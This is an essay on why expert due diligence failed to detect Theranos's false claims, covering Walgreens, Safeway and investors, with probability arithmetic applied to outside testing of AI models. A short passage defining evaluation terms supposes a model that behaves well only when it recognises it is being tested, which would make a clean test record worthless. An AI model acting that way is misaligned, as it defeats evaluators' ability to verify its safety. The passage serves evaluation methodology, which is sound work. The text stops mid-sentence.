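# Why expert due diligence failed on false technology claims and what that means for AI evaluation

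## What an outside check of a technology can and cannot show

Due diligence means the checks that an investor, a business partner or a board of directors makes before relying on a company's claims. An investor checks before buying shares, a partner before offering the company's product to its own customers, and a board for as long as it oversees the managers. Any of them may hire lawyers to read the contracts, accountants to examine the books, and scientists or engineers to assess the technology.

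Outside checks of new technology sometimes fail badly. Theranos, a blood-testing company, and Nikola, a truck maker, both won money and well-known partners for products that did not do what the companies said, even though knowledgeable people had looked at them first. Outsiders who test advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour face a similar difficulty, since they depend on the companies that build the models for access to what they examine. How much such a check can establish depends partly on practice and partly on probability, and the probability is simple enough to calculate by hand.

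### What the checks usually consist of

The best figures on due diligence come from venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms. The average firm considered about 200 companies a year and invested in four. The average deal took 83 days to close, during which the firm spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. Firms that invest in more mature companies spent 184 hours and called 13 references, while firms that invest early spent 81 hours and called eight.

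The 118 hours are about three weeks' work for one person, and in that time investors judge the managers, the market, the competitors, the price and the company's legal position as well as the technology. According to Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, the usual activities include meetings with the startup's staff, reference checks, conversations with customers and outside experts, data analysis and financial modelling. None of these requires anyone to run the product on inputs that the investor chose. An outside expert who is consulted might do that, or might read the company's slides and give an opinion. Gompers and colleagues report the hours as a single total, so the share that goes to technical testing is unknown. It is probably small in most deals, because the hours have to cover so much else.

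In the survey, 47% of firms named the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment and 13% named the product, although 34% of healthcare investors put the product first. Some 44% said they often decide on gut feeling. This is partly reasonable, because a young company may have no finished product to test and no sales to analyse. But a third party who hears that "the investors did their due diligence" learns very little about whether anybody tested the machine.

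Competition shortens the checks further. An investor who asks for another month of tests may lose the deal to a rival who doesn't. Fu and Taylor used mobile phone location data to estimate how long investors and startup employees spent together before roughly 22,000 American deals. When twice as many rival investors were meeting a startup, the eventual investor had spent 13% fewer hours with it. The method misses video calls and desk research, so it measures only part of the work.

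### Demonstrations and control of the test

Investors often get a product demonstration instead of a test, and the party that wants to be believed arranges it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a company that is offering its shares and presents an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of its new technology.

The problem is that whoever arranges the test controls it, choosing the inputs, the apparatus, the conditions and the records kept. With a blood analyser, they decide whose blood is tested, which machine analyses it, how long that takes, and whether failed runs are recorded.

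How much a success should change an observer's belief in a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the belief. To update a belief, the observer converts its probability to odds (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4) and multiplies the odds by the ratio.

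Counting cases gives the same answer and is easier to follow. Imagine 1,000 companies that each claim to have a working device, and suppose 200 of them do. An investor who picks a company at random starts with a 20% chance of finding a working device. Suppose a working device passes a test 95% of the time, so 190 of the 200 pass.

If the seller runs the test instead, a fake might pass 90% of the time, because the seller can pick easy samples or secretly do the real work on another machine. Then 720 of the 800 fakes pass, along with 190 working devices. For an investor who has just watched a success, the chance that the device works has risen from 20% to about 21% (190 of 910).

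If the checker instead supplies blind samples, for which the checker knows the right answer and the seller does not, a fake can pass only by luck. If that happens 5% of the time, 40 fakes pass. Of the 230 successes, 190 are then real, so the chance that a success is real rises to about 83%. This increase comes entirely from changing who controls the test, since the working devices are no better than before.

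| Result | Probability if the device works | Probability if it is a fake | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it works, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the seller's test | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Fails the seller's test | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Passes the checker's blind test | 95% | 5% | 19 | 83% |
| Fails the checker's blind test | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 1% |

"Fake" here covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. An inventor who sincerely believes in a device may choose conditions that make it look better than it is, and the arithmetic is the same as it would be for a fraud.

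A seller benefits from controlling the test even if they hide nothing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have a device that works, and investors will pay only if the chance that a device works is at least 50%. Each seller doesn't know whether its device works, and may design the test but must publish the result. The seller's best choice is a test that passes every working device and a quarter of the devices that don't work. Then 200 working devices and 200 that don't work pass, so a device that passes has exactly a 50% chance of working, and investors pay. They fund 400 companies, twice as many as have a working device, even though they know exactly how the test was built.

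### Ten witnesses and one piece of evidence

Suppose ten investors watch the same staged demonstration and all come away impressed. Their ten favourable opinions are little better than one, because they all report a single event, and if a trick produced the success, it produced it for all of them. Say that a fake would pass this demonstration half the time, and that a success is 1.9 times as likely if the technology is genuine. One success then raises the probability that the technology is genuine from 20% to 32%. Counting the ten opinions as ten separate tests would wrongly raise it to more than 99%. Having ten observers does help somewhat, since one of them might notice something odd, but only if whatever would reveal the trick is in view. Ten separate demonstrations would not help much if the same hidden arrangement were behind each.

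Passing repeated blind tests strengthens the evidence for a device, because a fake can pass only by luck, and luck does not reliably repeat. If two checkers each bring their own samples and the device passes both times, a 20% initial probability that it works rises to about 99%.

Later investors often haven't seen even the staged demonstration, only that other people invested. According to Gompers and colleagues, 20% of the deals that venture firms consider come from other investors. When people treat one another's decisions as evidence, the result can be an informational cascade, which *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines as a situation in which a person does best to copy those who went before, whatever that person's own information suggests.

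Their simplest model has people deciding in turn whether to adopt something that costs one half and is equally likely to be worth one or nothing. Each person gets a private hint, which is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people did but not their hints. The first person follows her hint. If the second person's hint agrees with her choice, he does the same; if it disagrees, the evidence balances and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. The third person now adopts even if her own hint is unfavorable, because two adoptions outweigh one hint, so later people learn nothing about her hint from her choice. The fourth person is then in the same position as the third, as is everyone after, and a hundred adoptions may be based on the hints of two people.

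The copying can be rational at every step and still lead to the wrong choice. If each hint is right 70% of the time, a long line of people will end up in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time, according to the formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derive, although pooling the same hints would almost always give the right answer. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker case. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, with a very slight prior reason (51% to 49%) to prefer restaurant A. Ninety-nine of them have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first, and all hundred eat at A.

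Unlike the people in these queues, real investors can talk to each other. In the variant where people see earlier hints as well as earlier choices, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that enough contrary hints will eventually reverse the crowd's choice. It is therefore useful to ask an earlier investor what she tested and who controlled the test, since the fact that she invested may add nothing. The same model explains why confidence in a company can collapse overnight. The crowd relied on very little information, so a small amount of new public information is enough to change its mind.

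### Reading a refusal

A company can also decline to be tested. That is evidence too, and there is a well-known argument that it should be damning.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain why sellers disclose quality. A seller offers a closed box and knows how many apples it holds, from none to 100. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards for free. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers who reason this way assume the worst consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so any seller with something in the box does better to reveal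 it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may report or conceal each fact about his product but may not misreport it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" towards anything withheld, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom notes that this holds only if the buyer can tell that something is missing, which is a strong condition. He also shows that if the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, up to that limit. An investor with 118 hours is in a similar position to this buyer.

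The argument weakens when disclosure has a cost. A company with a working device may have trade secrets that could reach a competitor if it let a stranger open the machine. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia built this cost into a model in 1983, and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets it out step by step. A manager sees how good the news is and publishes it only if it is above some threshold. When the manager stays silent, outsiders cannot tell whether the news is bad or just not good enough to justify the cost of revealing it. A higher cost raises the threshold, so more good news goes unpublished. At zero cost the threshold disappears, and the model gives the same result as Grossman's and Milgrom's.

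Fakes are harder to spot when honest firms also refuse independent tests. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 companies are fakes and that they refuse 95% of the time, which makes 760 refusals. If the 200 working firms refuse half the time, they add 100 more, and a refusal lowers the chance of a working device from 20% to about 12%. If they refuse 90% of the time, because everyone in the industry guards its secrets, they add 180, and a refusal lowers the chance only to about 19%.

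A company's agreement to be tested is also evidence. Before anyone runs the test, agreeing to it raises the probability that the company's claim is true from 20% to 71% in the first industry and to 33% in the secretive one.

How much a refusal reveals therefore depends on what was asked for. An honest firm may refuse to let outsiders take its machine apart because that would threaten real trade secrets, but it has little reason to refuse to run twenty blind samples through the closed machine, which would threaten hardly any. People seem to be less suspicious of refusals than they should be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players on the receiving end were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.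 Investors in a new kind of device seldom get such feedback, since the truth may take years to come out.

### Can, cannot and will not

The claims discussed so far have been that a product can do something, and a single success in a fair test can prove a claim of that kind. If an analyser returns the right values for a substance in fifty blind samples, it can measure that substance, and a later failure would show only that it does so unreliably.

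Claims that a product cannot or will not do something are much harder to establish. A system that misbehaves once in every thousand uses would get through 300 randomly chosen trials without incident 74% of the time. A perfectly safe system would do so every time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean record is about 1.35, not much better than that of the seller's staged demonstration. Raising the ratio to 20 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a system that misbehaves once in a million uses would almost always pass those too. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use. If the misbehaviour appears only in conditions that nobody tried, the ratio stays at 1 however many trials there are.

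The claim that a product cannot do something and the claim that it will not also fail in different ways. When testers try to get a product to do something and it doesn't, the product may be incapable of it, or the testers may have missed a method that someone more skilled could find later. Someone who claims that the product will not do it concedes that it can, and is predicting how it will behave, including in situations that have not arisen yet. No number of demonstrations proves either claim, though a determined search by people who control the test can make both more believable.

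### Terms for outside tests of AI models

Much AI safety testing concerns claims of absence, for example that a model cannot help someone build a weapon or will not deceive its users. Sellers usually exaggerate what a product can do, but a company with a powerful AI model may gain by understating a danger. The arithmetic holds even if nobody is dishonest.

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. The developer is the company that builds the model and decides who may examine it. An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings.

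A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training, so an evaluator may test a different checkpoint from the one the public later uses. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is probably testing it. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, and it recognised every test, its clean record would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because a model that always behaved well would be just as likely to produce that record.

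Redaction is the removal of information from a report before publication at the developer's request. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's organization, with almost the same access as an employee. In financial auditing, a scope limitation is an auditor's inability to get the evidence needed for an opinion. If the limitation is serious, the auditor must qualify the opinion or give none.

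## Theranos and its retail partners: experts without a machine to test

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 after dropping out of college. She said the company had a small analyser that could run the full range of laboratory blood tests on a few drops from a finger, in under an hour and for much less than ordinary laboratories charged. In early 2010, she and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, began offering the analyser to the American drugstore chain Walgreens and supermarket chain Safeway. The plan was to put analysers in stores so that customers could get blood tests while they shopped.

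Theranos had two devices. The older one, the Edison, took one sample at a time and could run only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance. The newer one, the miniLab, was still in development and would use other methods as well. According to a complaint against Balwani by the American securities regulator, the SEC (2018), once Theranos was serving patients it offered more than 200 tests and at its peak ran 12 of them on the Edison. It ran another 50 to 60 on other makers' analysers, which it had modified to take small samples. For the rest it used standard laboratory equipment or sent the blood elsewhere. It never used the miniLab to test a patient. The complaint does not name the retailers, but the Los Angeles Times (2018) identified "Pharmacy A" as apparently Walgreens, and "Grocery A" fits Safeway.

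### The Johns Hopkins review

Walgreens asked a team from the Johns Hopkins School of Medicine, including two of its laboratory directors, for an opinion on Theranos's technology. The team looked at test data, saw a demonstration and called the technology "novel and sound", according to Walgreens' *Motion for Summary Judgment as to All Class Claims* (2023), filed after patients sued the company. The team listed accuracy as a special strength and found no major weaknesses.

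In *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Walgreens' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the patients' lawyers (Sobol, Heller and colleagues, 2023) described the same review as a two-page report from a four-hour meeting. They said it relied on data supplied by Theranos and carried a disclaimer that Hopkins was not endorsing any product. At a hearing in 2023, one of the lawyers said that the Hopkins staff hadn't even seen the technology in person, according to Courthouse News. The two sides disagree about whether there was a machine in the room, but neither claims that Hopkins tested one.

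A Hopkins scientist told Holmes that his researchers needed the device in their own Baltimore laboratory to verify it for Walgreens, and she agreed to provide one, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in California Healthline's *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight*. Theranos never delivered it, according to the same report, cited in Mukherjee's (2016) *Walgreens Reportedly Struck Theranos Deal Without Verifying the Tech*.

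Without a device, the scientists could only judge whether Theranos's figures looked right. Much of what Theranos showed its partners was correlation data, which compares results from a Theranos machine with results from a commercial one. An expert can tell from such data whether the two sets agree, but not whether the first set really came from a Theranos machine or whether someone left out the samples that disagreed. Wade Miquelon, then Walgreens' chief financial officer, conceded at Holmes's trial that the laboratory Walgreens hired was "interpreting data they were given as opposed to taking the machine apart", Fortune reported.

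Hopkins, which gave Walgreens its independent opinion of Theranos, was also a possible partner of the company. The director of Hopkins's clinical pathology laboratory had been talking to Theranos for two years about using the technology at Hopkins, and the team wrote in its report that the two would keep looking for ways to collaborate. The team disclosed this interest, and it doesn't make the report dishonest.

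The accounts also differ on the date. The Journal placed the meeting in the spring of 2011, while Walgreens dated the review to April 2010. The earlier date is more likely, because the patients' lawyers, who disputed almost everything else about the review, also put it before Walgreens signed its first contract with Theranos on July 30, 2010. The Journal's sources may have misremembered the year or described a later meeting. In either case, Walgreens had the Hopkins report about three months before it signed the contract, and it signed without a test by Hopkins.

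### What Kevin Hunter asked for

Walgreens had also hired Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant who had spent eight years at Quest Diagnostics, one of the largest American testing companies. In June 2010 he wrote that Theranos could be a "game changer" and recommended a close look at the science. On August 24, less than four weeks after the contract, he went with a Walgreens delegation to Theranos's offices in Palo Alto for two days of meetings.

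John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), in an excerpt published by Knopf Doubleday, describes the visit. Hunter had asked to see the laboratory and to have Theranos run a live vitamin D test on his own blood and on that of Jay Rosan, the Walgreens executive leading the visit. The two men would then go to Stanford Hospital the same evening, where a pathologist was standing by to draw their blood again so that Hunter could compare the results. Holmes said that she hadn't had enough notice for the test, although Hunter had asked two weeks earlier. She first said that he could see the laboratory if there was time, then took Rosan aside, and Rosan came back to tell Hunter that it wasn't going to happen.

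The hospital comparison would have exposed no trade secrets, since the machine could have stayed closed. But a correct vitamin D result would have been little evidence about the other tests that Theranos claimed its devices could run. It had given Walgreens a list of 192 tests, and half of them needed methods that the Edison didn't have. Theranos could also have carried the blood out of sight and used another company's analyser. To rule that out, Hunter would have had to watch the sample go into the device and the result come out, or better, to have the device in a laboratory that Theranos didn't run, as Hopkins had asked.

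According to Sobol and colleagues, Hunter also suggested to Walgreens that a reputable laboratory run parallel tests, that Walgreens station a project director inside Theranos's offices, and that someone open the device to see how it worked. Walgreens did none of this and forbade him to open the device. It later asked him to stay away from meetings with Theranos and moved him to planning how the partnership would operate.

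Walgreens apparently did have a device at one point. Theranos supplied it for validation but chose which tests it ran, and according to Mukherjee these were unusual ones that Walgreens couldn't easily compare with anyone else's.

Walgreens disputed Hunter's version of events, and documents from 2010 partly support the company. After the August visit, Hunter wrote that everyone had "walked away feeling good". He warned of "overselling or overstating" how far the science had progressed, but he did so in a section about computer systems. Walgreens executives testified that he never told them the technology didn't work, and in 2014 he tried to rejoin the project. His account became harsher in a deposition twelve years after the visit, when he knew the outcome. Still, he could have wanted a comparison with another laboratory in 2010 without believing that Theranos was a fraud, and Walgreens's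 long list of the checks it made includes no such comparison.

### Safeway's hundred hours

Safeway signed its contract in September 2010, after what its chief executive, Steven Burd, called "at least 100 hours" of due diligence. That is close to the average that venture capital firms report. Hopkins experts told Burd that they hadn't been able to keep the machine long enough to validate it, according to Axios' *Theranos trial reveals investors' questionable due diligence*. Dark Daily, a laboratory trade publication, reported from Burd's testimony that he also knew nobody had tried the technology at scale.

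Safeway soon had more direct evidence, when Holmes demonstrated the device at a board meeting in March 2011. According to Quartz, it made a lot of noise and did nothing else. This failure was more informative than a success would have been, because the seller had chosen the conditions. Safeway then tried the service at its headquarters, where results that should have taken 20 to 30 minutes sometimes took three to five days. Samples went missing, and Burd said some results "didn't make any sense".

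Safeway carried on anyway, spending nearly $400 million, most of it on remodelling 969 stores, and hiring 26 people to draw blood. According to the SEC, when Safeway's general counsel asked about a rumour that the analysers had technical problems, Holmes and Balwani said there were none and that the device could run 90% of the tests doctors usually order. In November 2012 Burd wrote to Theranos that he felt "like a jogger running in place waiting for the stop light to turn green". Safeway never launched the service to the public.

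### A certificate for the wrong machines

In 2011, Walgreens worried mainly that the Food and Drug Administration would object to unapproved devices in its stores. Under a new agreement in June 2012, Walgreens would collect the blood and Theranos would analyse it in its own central laboratory. The laboratory needed a federal certificate under the CLIA rules. To keep it, the laboratory had to pass inspections and regular proficiency tests, which check a laboratory's results on blind samples.

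The inspectors were certifying a laboratory, and a laboratory can do well using any good machine. Theranos ran its proficiency tests on conventional equipment, so its certificate showed that its staff could operate ordinary analysers. This was not the check that Hunter had wanted, because it had no bearing on whether the Edison worked.

The patients' lawyers argued that Walgreens knew this because Theranos gave two Walgreens executives proficiency reports in June 2012 that named the equipment. Walgreens replied that its people had never seen those pages. It said Holmes had asked her staff to print only the inspector's report, which didn't identify the machines.

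In October 2012 Walgreens sent another former Quest executive, Paul Rust, to review the results. He reported "excellent performance". But according to Sobol and colleagues, Rosan had told him only to read and write about the data Theranos provided, and the summaries he saw didn't say which machines Theranos had used. Rust had told Rosan that laboratories often break the rules of proficiency testing and that a meaningful review would require visiting the laboratory and questioning the scientists, but Rosan assured him the testing was fine. Walgreens counted Rust's report as further expert support, although it was based on another version of the same uninformative evidence.

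### The demonstrations of July and August 2013

Walgreens planned to open the service to the public in September 2013. As the date approached, Holmes and Balwani realised that the miniLab wouldn't be ready, and the Edison could run only immunoassays. In July they told their engineers to modify commercial analyzers, which normally need blood from a vein, to work with blood from a finger.

In the same weeks, Theranos put on demonstrations for Walgreens executives. In the SEC's account, Holmes had her staff place Edisons and miniLabs in a room, where staff pricked the executives' fingers and collected the blood. The executives assumed the blood would go into the miniLabs in front of them, but Theranos ran part of the testing out of sight on the modified commercial machines and reported the results later.

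Theranos also controlled how much of any failure the executives saw. It used a "demo app" that hid errors in the procedure, and its staff corrected or removed results they thought questionable before sending them out, as Walgreens said after the evidence from the criminal trials became available. A good set of results therefore didn't show that the devices in the room had worked, or even that the hidden ones had worked well, so the likelihood ratio of such a success is close to 1.

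Walgreens had agreed the main terms of the deal a year before the demonstrations, so they can't explain why it made the deal. Under the 2012 agreement it bought a $40 million note, a loan that it could convert into Theranos shares, and promised a $100 million "innovation fee" in instalments as the project reached milestones. The demonstrations did reassure Walgreens just before the launch, when Theranos needed cash. Holmes asked in August 2013 for the fee to be paid early, according to Santos's account of Miquelon's testimony in *Wallgreens (Holmes' Criminal Fraud Trial Update #10)*. Late that year Theranos had about $30 million left, enough for a few months. On December 31 Walgreens agreed to bring forward $75 million of the fee. The SEC alleged that Walgreens would not have paid early if it had known that other companies' machines were doing most of the testing.

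The service opened in one Palo Alto store in September 2013 and spread to 40 more around Phoenix. About 40% of the tests there turned out to need blood from a vein. Nurses in the stores questioned the results. In 2014, Walgreens' chief medical officer looked at four patients' reports and recommended sending abnormal cases to a traditional laboratory for a second test. According to the patients, Theranos showed him more correlation data instead. Walgreens says he was satisfied.

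Once the tests were on sale, outsiders could check them without borrowing a machine from Theranos. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* compared 22 common tests from Theranos with the same tests from Quest and LabCorp in 60 people in Phoenix, much as Hunter had proposed to do with two people and a hospital. By then patients were already relying on the results. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2015 that Theranos was running most of its tests on other companies' machines, and Walgreens ended the partnership in June 2016, after Theranos had voided two years of Edison results.

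### Why the partners went ahead

The usual explanation is fear of losing the deal to a rival. Walgreens executives worried that Theranos would pick another drugstore chain if they pressed Holmes too hard, according to Journal reporting quoted by Retail Dive. The patients' lawyers cited a stated priority to "move extremely fast" and concern that CVS would get the deal first. Miquelon himself testified about pressure to move quickly (Budman, *Former Walgreens Executive Testifies in Elizabeth Holmes Fraud Trial*).

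This explains well why Walgreens signed in the summer of 2010, within months of first hearing from Theranos, but it fits the next three years less well. The July 2010 contract gave Walgreens exclusive rights, so the immediate danger of losing the deal had eased by the time Hunter arrived in Palo Alto. Walgreens still accepted the refusals. In June 2011 it postponed the launch until the regulatory questions were settled, even though Theranos might have gone to a competitor. Since Walgreens was evidently willing to risk the partnership over regulation, it could have taken a similar risk to get a test.

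The testimony suggests that the executives mostly believed in Theranos. Miquelon called it "one of the most exciting companies we'd seen", and in 2015, after he had left Walgreens and Theranos was in trouble, he was still writing to Holmes to encourage her. Burd was impressed by her too. They also expected to make a great deal of money. Holmes had told Walgreens to expect $2 billion a year in revenue within a couple of years. Some of them seem to have thought the device would work eventually. One Walgreens executive told Hunter that they had to "assume that the technology [was] going to be real", and that with Walgreens' help Theranos could get there. Anyone who thinks this way will see a failed test as only a delay, and so has less reason to insist on one. Fear of CVS probably explains the hurry at the start, but belief in the product better explains why they never ran the check afterwards.

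### Whether the partners could have found out

At Holmes's trial her lawyers argued that the retailers had known what they were buying. These were large companies with plenty of lawyers and access to any expert they wanted. According to Courthouse News, Miquelon conceded that Walgreens had understood that the Edison wasn't a finished product and might still need federal approval. Both retailers had negotiated ways out of their contracts, which suggests they saw some risk.

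The prosecution answered that Holmes had deceived them about the very things they were checking. Miquelon said Walgreens had understood that Theranos would run "the vast majority of tests" on its own machines. Holmes and Balwani admitted that they never told Walgreens about the modified commercial machines, so even if Walgreens had accepted that Theranos's product was unfinished, it had not agreed to a substitute. Holmes had also sent Walgreens supposedly independent reports that carried drug companies' logos but that Theranos had written itself.

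The defence was right that the retailers could have insisted on a proper test, and the prosecution was right that the evidence they did check was false. Another expert reading the correlation data, or another hundred hours of meetings, would have produced another favourable report. A test on a machine outside Theranos's control would have got past the deception, and the partners didn't need to suspect fraud to ask for one. Hopkins and Hunter both asked for ordinary scientific reasons. When Theranos failed to provide what they asked for, Walgreens could have refused to sign, or later refused to pay, but it did neither.

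The courts treated the retailers as victims but did not clear Walgreens of blame. After juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud, the judge ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution, including $54.5 million for Safeway and Walgreens, according to Courthouse News. An appeals court upheld the order in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025). In the patients' case, however, G2 Intelligence's *Labs in Court* (2023) reported that the Arizona court refused to dismiss the claims against Walgreens before trial, leaving a jury to decide whether the company had been wilfully blind. The patients later reached a $44 million settlement with some of the defendants, according to Keller Rohrback, one of their law firms.

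## Theranos and its investors and board: staged demonstrations and borrowed endorsements

Theranos opened its service at Walgreens in September 2013. From late that year to 2015, it raised more than $700 million from investors in two rounds, according to the SEC's (2018) complaint against Holmes and the company. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations, but witnesses at the later criminal trials described much of the same conduct under oath.

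Unlike Walgreens in 2010, these investors could try the tests without borrowing a machine, because the tests were now on sale in a Palo Alto drugstore.

### A meeting, a finger-prick and a binder

An investor usually started with a meeting at Theranos's headquarters, where Holmes talked about her fear of needles and her hope of catching diseases earlier. She and Balwani then often led the visitor to another room to see the company's desktop-sized analysers. A technician pricked the visitor's finger, collected the blood in a tiny tube called a nanotainer, and either put it into a machine or took it away. Theranos also sent investors a binder containing a letter from Holmes, a slide presentation, reports on work for drug companies, financial projections and press articles.

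Theranos employees testified that they put important visitors in a room with an Edison or a miniLab and let them believe it was testing their blood, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) on Holmes's and Balwani's appeals. The machine was running a "null protocol", which made it look busy, while Theranos secretly tested some of the samples elsewhere on other companies' analysers. A visitor could therefore have watched the blood go into the machine, heard it running and later received an accurate result without learning whether the machine could test blood.

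Some investors went further and took a doctor's order to a Walgreens store. This should have been a much better check, because the doctor chose the tests and the investor chose the day, but the SEC alleged that Holmes had told employees to remove any test from these orders that Theranos couldn't run from a finger-prick. This would have required Theranos to know which customers were investors. If an order listed ten tests and Theranos could run only six from a finger-prick, an ordinary patient would have needed a needle in the arm. An investor would have gotten a finger-prick and six results, and would naturally have concluded that the service worked as advertised. The only clue would have been the four missing results. A careful investor could have noticed them by comparing the report with the order, but might have assumed they were a clerical mistake.

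### Endorsements that rested on one another

Much of the binder appeared to show that others had endorsed Theranos. It included three reports on Theranos's work with drug companies, each bearing a well-known company's logo. According to the SEC, a drug company helped write one of them, and Theranos employees wrote the other two. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had put the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough on reports herself. Representatives of those companies testified that the companies had not validated the technology or allowed Theranos to use their logos.

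Pfizer had done technical due diligence on Theranos and formed an unfavourable expert opinion years before most of the investors arrived. Its representative testified that he found Theranos's answers to his questions oblique, deflective or evasive, and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Those later investors instead received a favourable report with Pfizer's logo on it. Venture capital firms call ten references for an average deal, and a single call to the right person at Pfizer could have revealed that the report did not reflect Pfizer's view.

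Holmes had sent Walgreens the same kind of report and told the company that military helicopters carried the analyser. She had told Safeway that soldiers were using it on the battlefield. The retailers' contracts therefore rested partly on claims about Pfizer and the army. The contracts then became evidence for investors, who saw photographs of the Walgreens testing centres and a map of the stores that would soon have them. An investor reassured by Pfizer, the military and Walgreens was counting some of the same evidence two or three times.

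The press articles were circular in a simpler way, because Holmes gave interviews to the Wall Street Journal, Wired and Fortune, the journalists reported what she told them, and Theranos put the articles in the binder. Fortune reported in June 2014 that Theranos bought no analysers from other companies. According to the SEC's separate complaint against Balwani, he discussed that article with investors and did not correct it. Roger Parloff, who wrote the article, later counted himself among the people critics had blamed for gullibility (Parloff, 2016, *Unsealed Investor Suit Alleges Specific Lies by Theranos*).

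By late 2014 the retail partnerships were also in trouble. Theranos's projections assumed its service would be in 800 or 900 Walgreens stores by the end of 2015. But in August 2014 the two companies had discussed cutting that year's expansion from 500 stores to 200, partly because too many customers still needed a needle. By December they were discussing having Theranos simply rent space. Holmes and Balwani told investors that more than 100 Safeway stores would open in January 2015, although Safeway and Theranos had stopped communicating by August 2014.

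Theranos's claims about its military work were the least supported. Its technology had been used in a study of burns, and three Defense Department contracts had brought in about $300,000. The investor Brian Grossman testified that Holmes and Balwani told him the department had generated $200 million in revenue. Balwani told another investor in late 2013 that the military provided 75% of Theranos's current revenue.

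Uncovering this didn't require an expert in blood testing. Pfizer knew that it hadn't endorsed the device, and the Defense Department knew what it had paid. The Food and Drug Administration had told Holmes that the analyser needed its clearance, while she was telling investors that she was seeking approval voluntarily. These organisations might not have answered an investor's questions, and Walgreens, which had its own money at stake, might not have wanted to discuss its doubts with a stranger. But an investor who asked Theranos to arrange such conversations would have learned something from a refusal, because a call to a customer reveals no trade secrets.

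### What Partner Fund Management asked about

Partner Fund Management, a San Francisco investment firm, bought $96.1 million of Theranos shares in February 2014 after two months of due diligence. It sued Theranos in October 2016. Judging by the answers described in its complaint, the fund had asked the right question, which was how many tests Theranos could run on its own machines.

Holmes and Balwani answered with specific figures. The fund alleged that on December 15, 2013, and again on January 10, 2014, they told it that Theranos had developed and validated tests covering between 1,000 and 1,050 billing codes, the standard codes that define laboratory tests in the United States. They said that Theranos was already using these tests on patients' samples with its own technology, that the codes covered 99.9% of laboratory requests, and that it had a technical solution for all 1,300 codes.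 They also said that Theranos had been secretive for ten years because it wanted to wait until it could offer everything its competitors did. On January 21 and 24, Balwani repeated that the company handled 99% to 99.9% of requests with its own technology.

The fund knew that some tests still needed blood from a vein, but thought they were only 1% or 2% of the total. It also believed that Theranos analysed nearly all of those on its own machines. In reality, the Edison never ran more than 12 tests for patients.

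Theranos called the suit baseless and said most of the statements in it came after the fund had invested, so they couldn't have influenced the decision. That objection may be fair for some parts of the complaint, but all four of these conversations took place before the fund invested. Theranos settled the case in 2017.

This was a more serious effort than many investors made, but it still failed because the fund was asking the people whose claim it was checking. Four conversations with Holmes and Balwani were little better than one. The fund might have learned more, at lower cost, by sending a dozen people with no visible connection to it to the Palo Alto store with doctors' orders and counting how many had blood drawn from a vein. This wouldn't have shown which machines Theranos was using, but it would have tested the claim that only 1% or 2% of tests needed blood from a vein.

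The fund says it began to learn the truth in October 2015 from the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the Edison ran between 15 and 25 tests. Theranos replied that in December 2014 it was running about 80 tests by its own methods. That is close to the SEC's figures only if "its own methods" includes the 50 to 60 tests Theranos ran on other companies' modified analysers. Even 80 was a small fraction of the number the fund had been led to expect.

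### Accounts without an auditor

Other investors asked for audited financial statements, which an outside accountant would have checked, so the figures wouldn't have depended on Holmes's word. They invested even though they didn't receive them.

This refusal should have counted for more than a refusal to open the machine, since an auditor's report on revenue doesn't reveal any of the chemistry. Very young companies often have no audited accounts because they have little to audit, and their investors reasonably accept this. But Theranos was more than ten years old and forecast over $100 million in revenue for 2014. A company of that size would normally have audited accounts, so the innocent explanation was much weaker.

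Audited accounts would also have settled the matter. Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, its corporate controller testified, and lost $57 million and $92 million in those years. Yet the binder projected more than $100 million of revenue for 2014 and about $1 billion for 2015. In October 2014, Balwani told potential investors that he was confident about the 2014 figure partly because more than nine months of the year had passed. The projections sent out that month included $46 million from hospitals, $40 million from drug companies and $9 million from doctors' offices, but Theranos earned nothing from any of them that year.

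The company gave different figures to different people, according to the SEC's two complaints:

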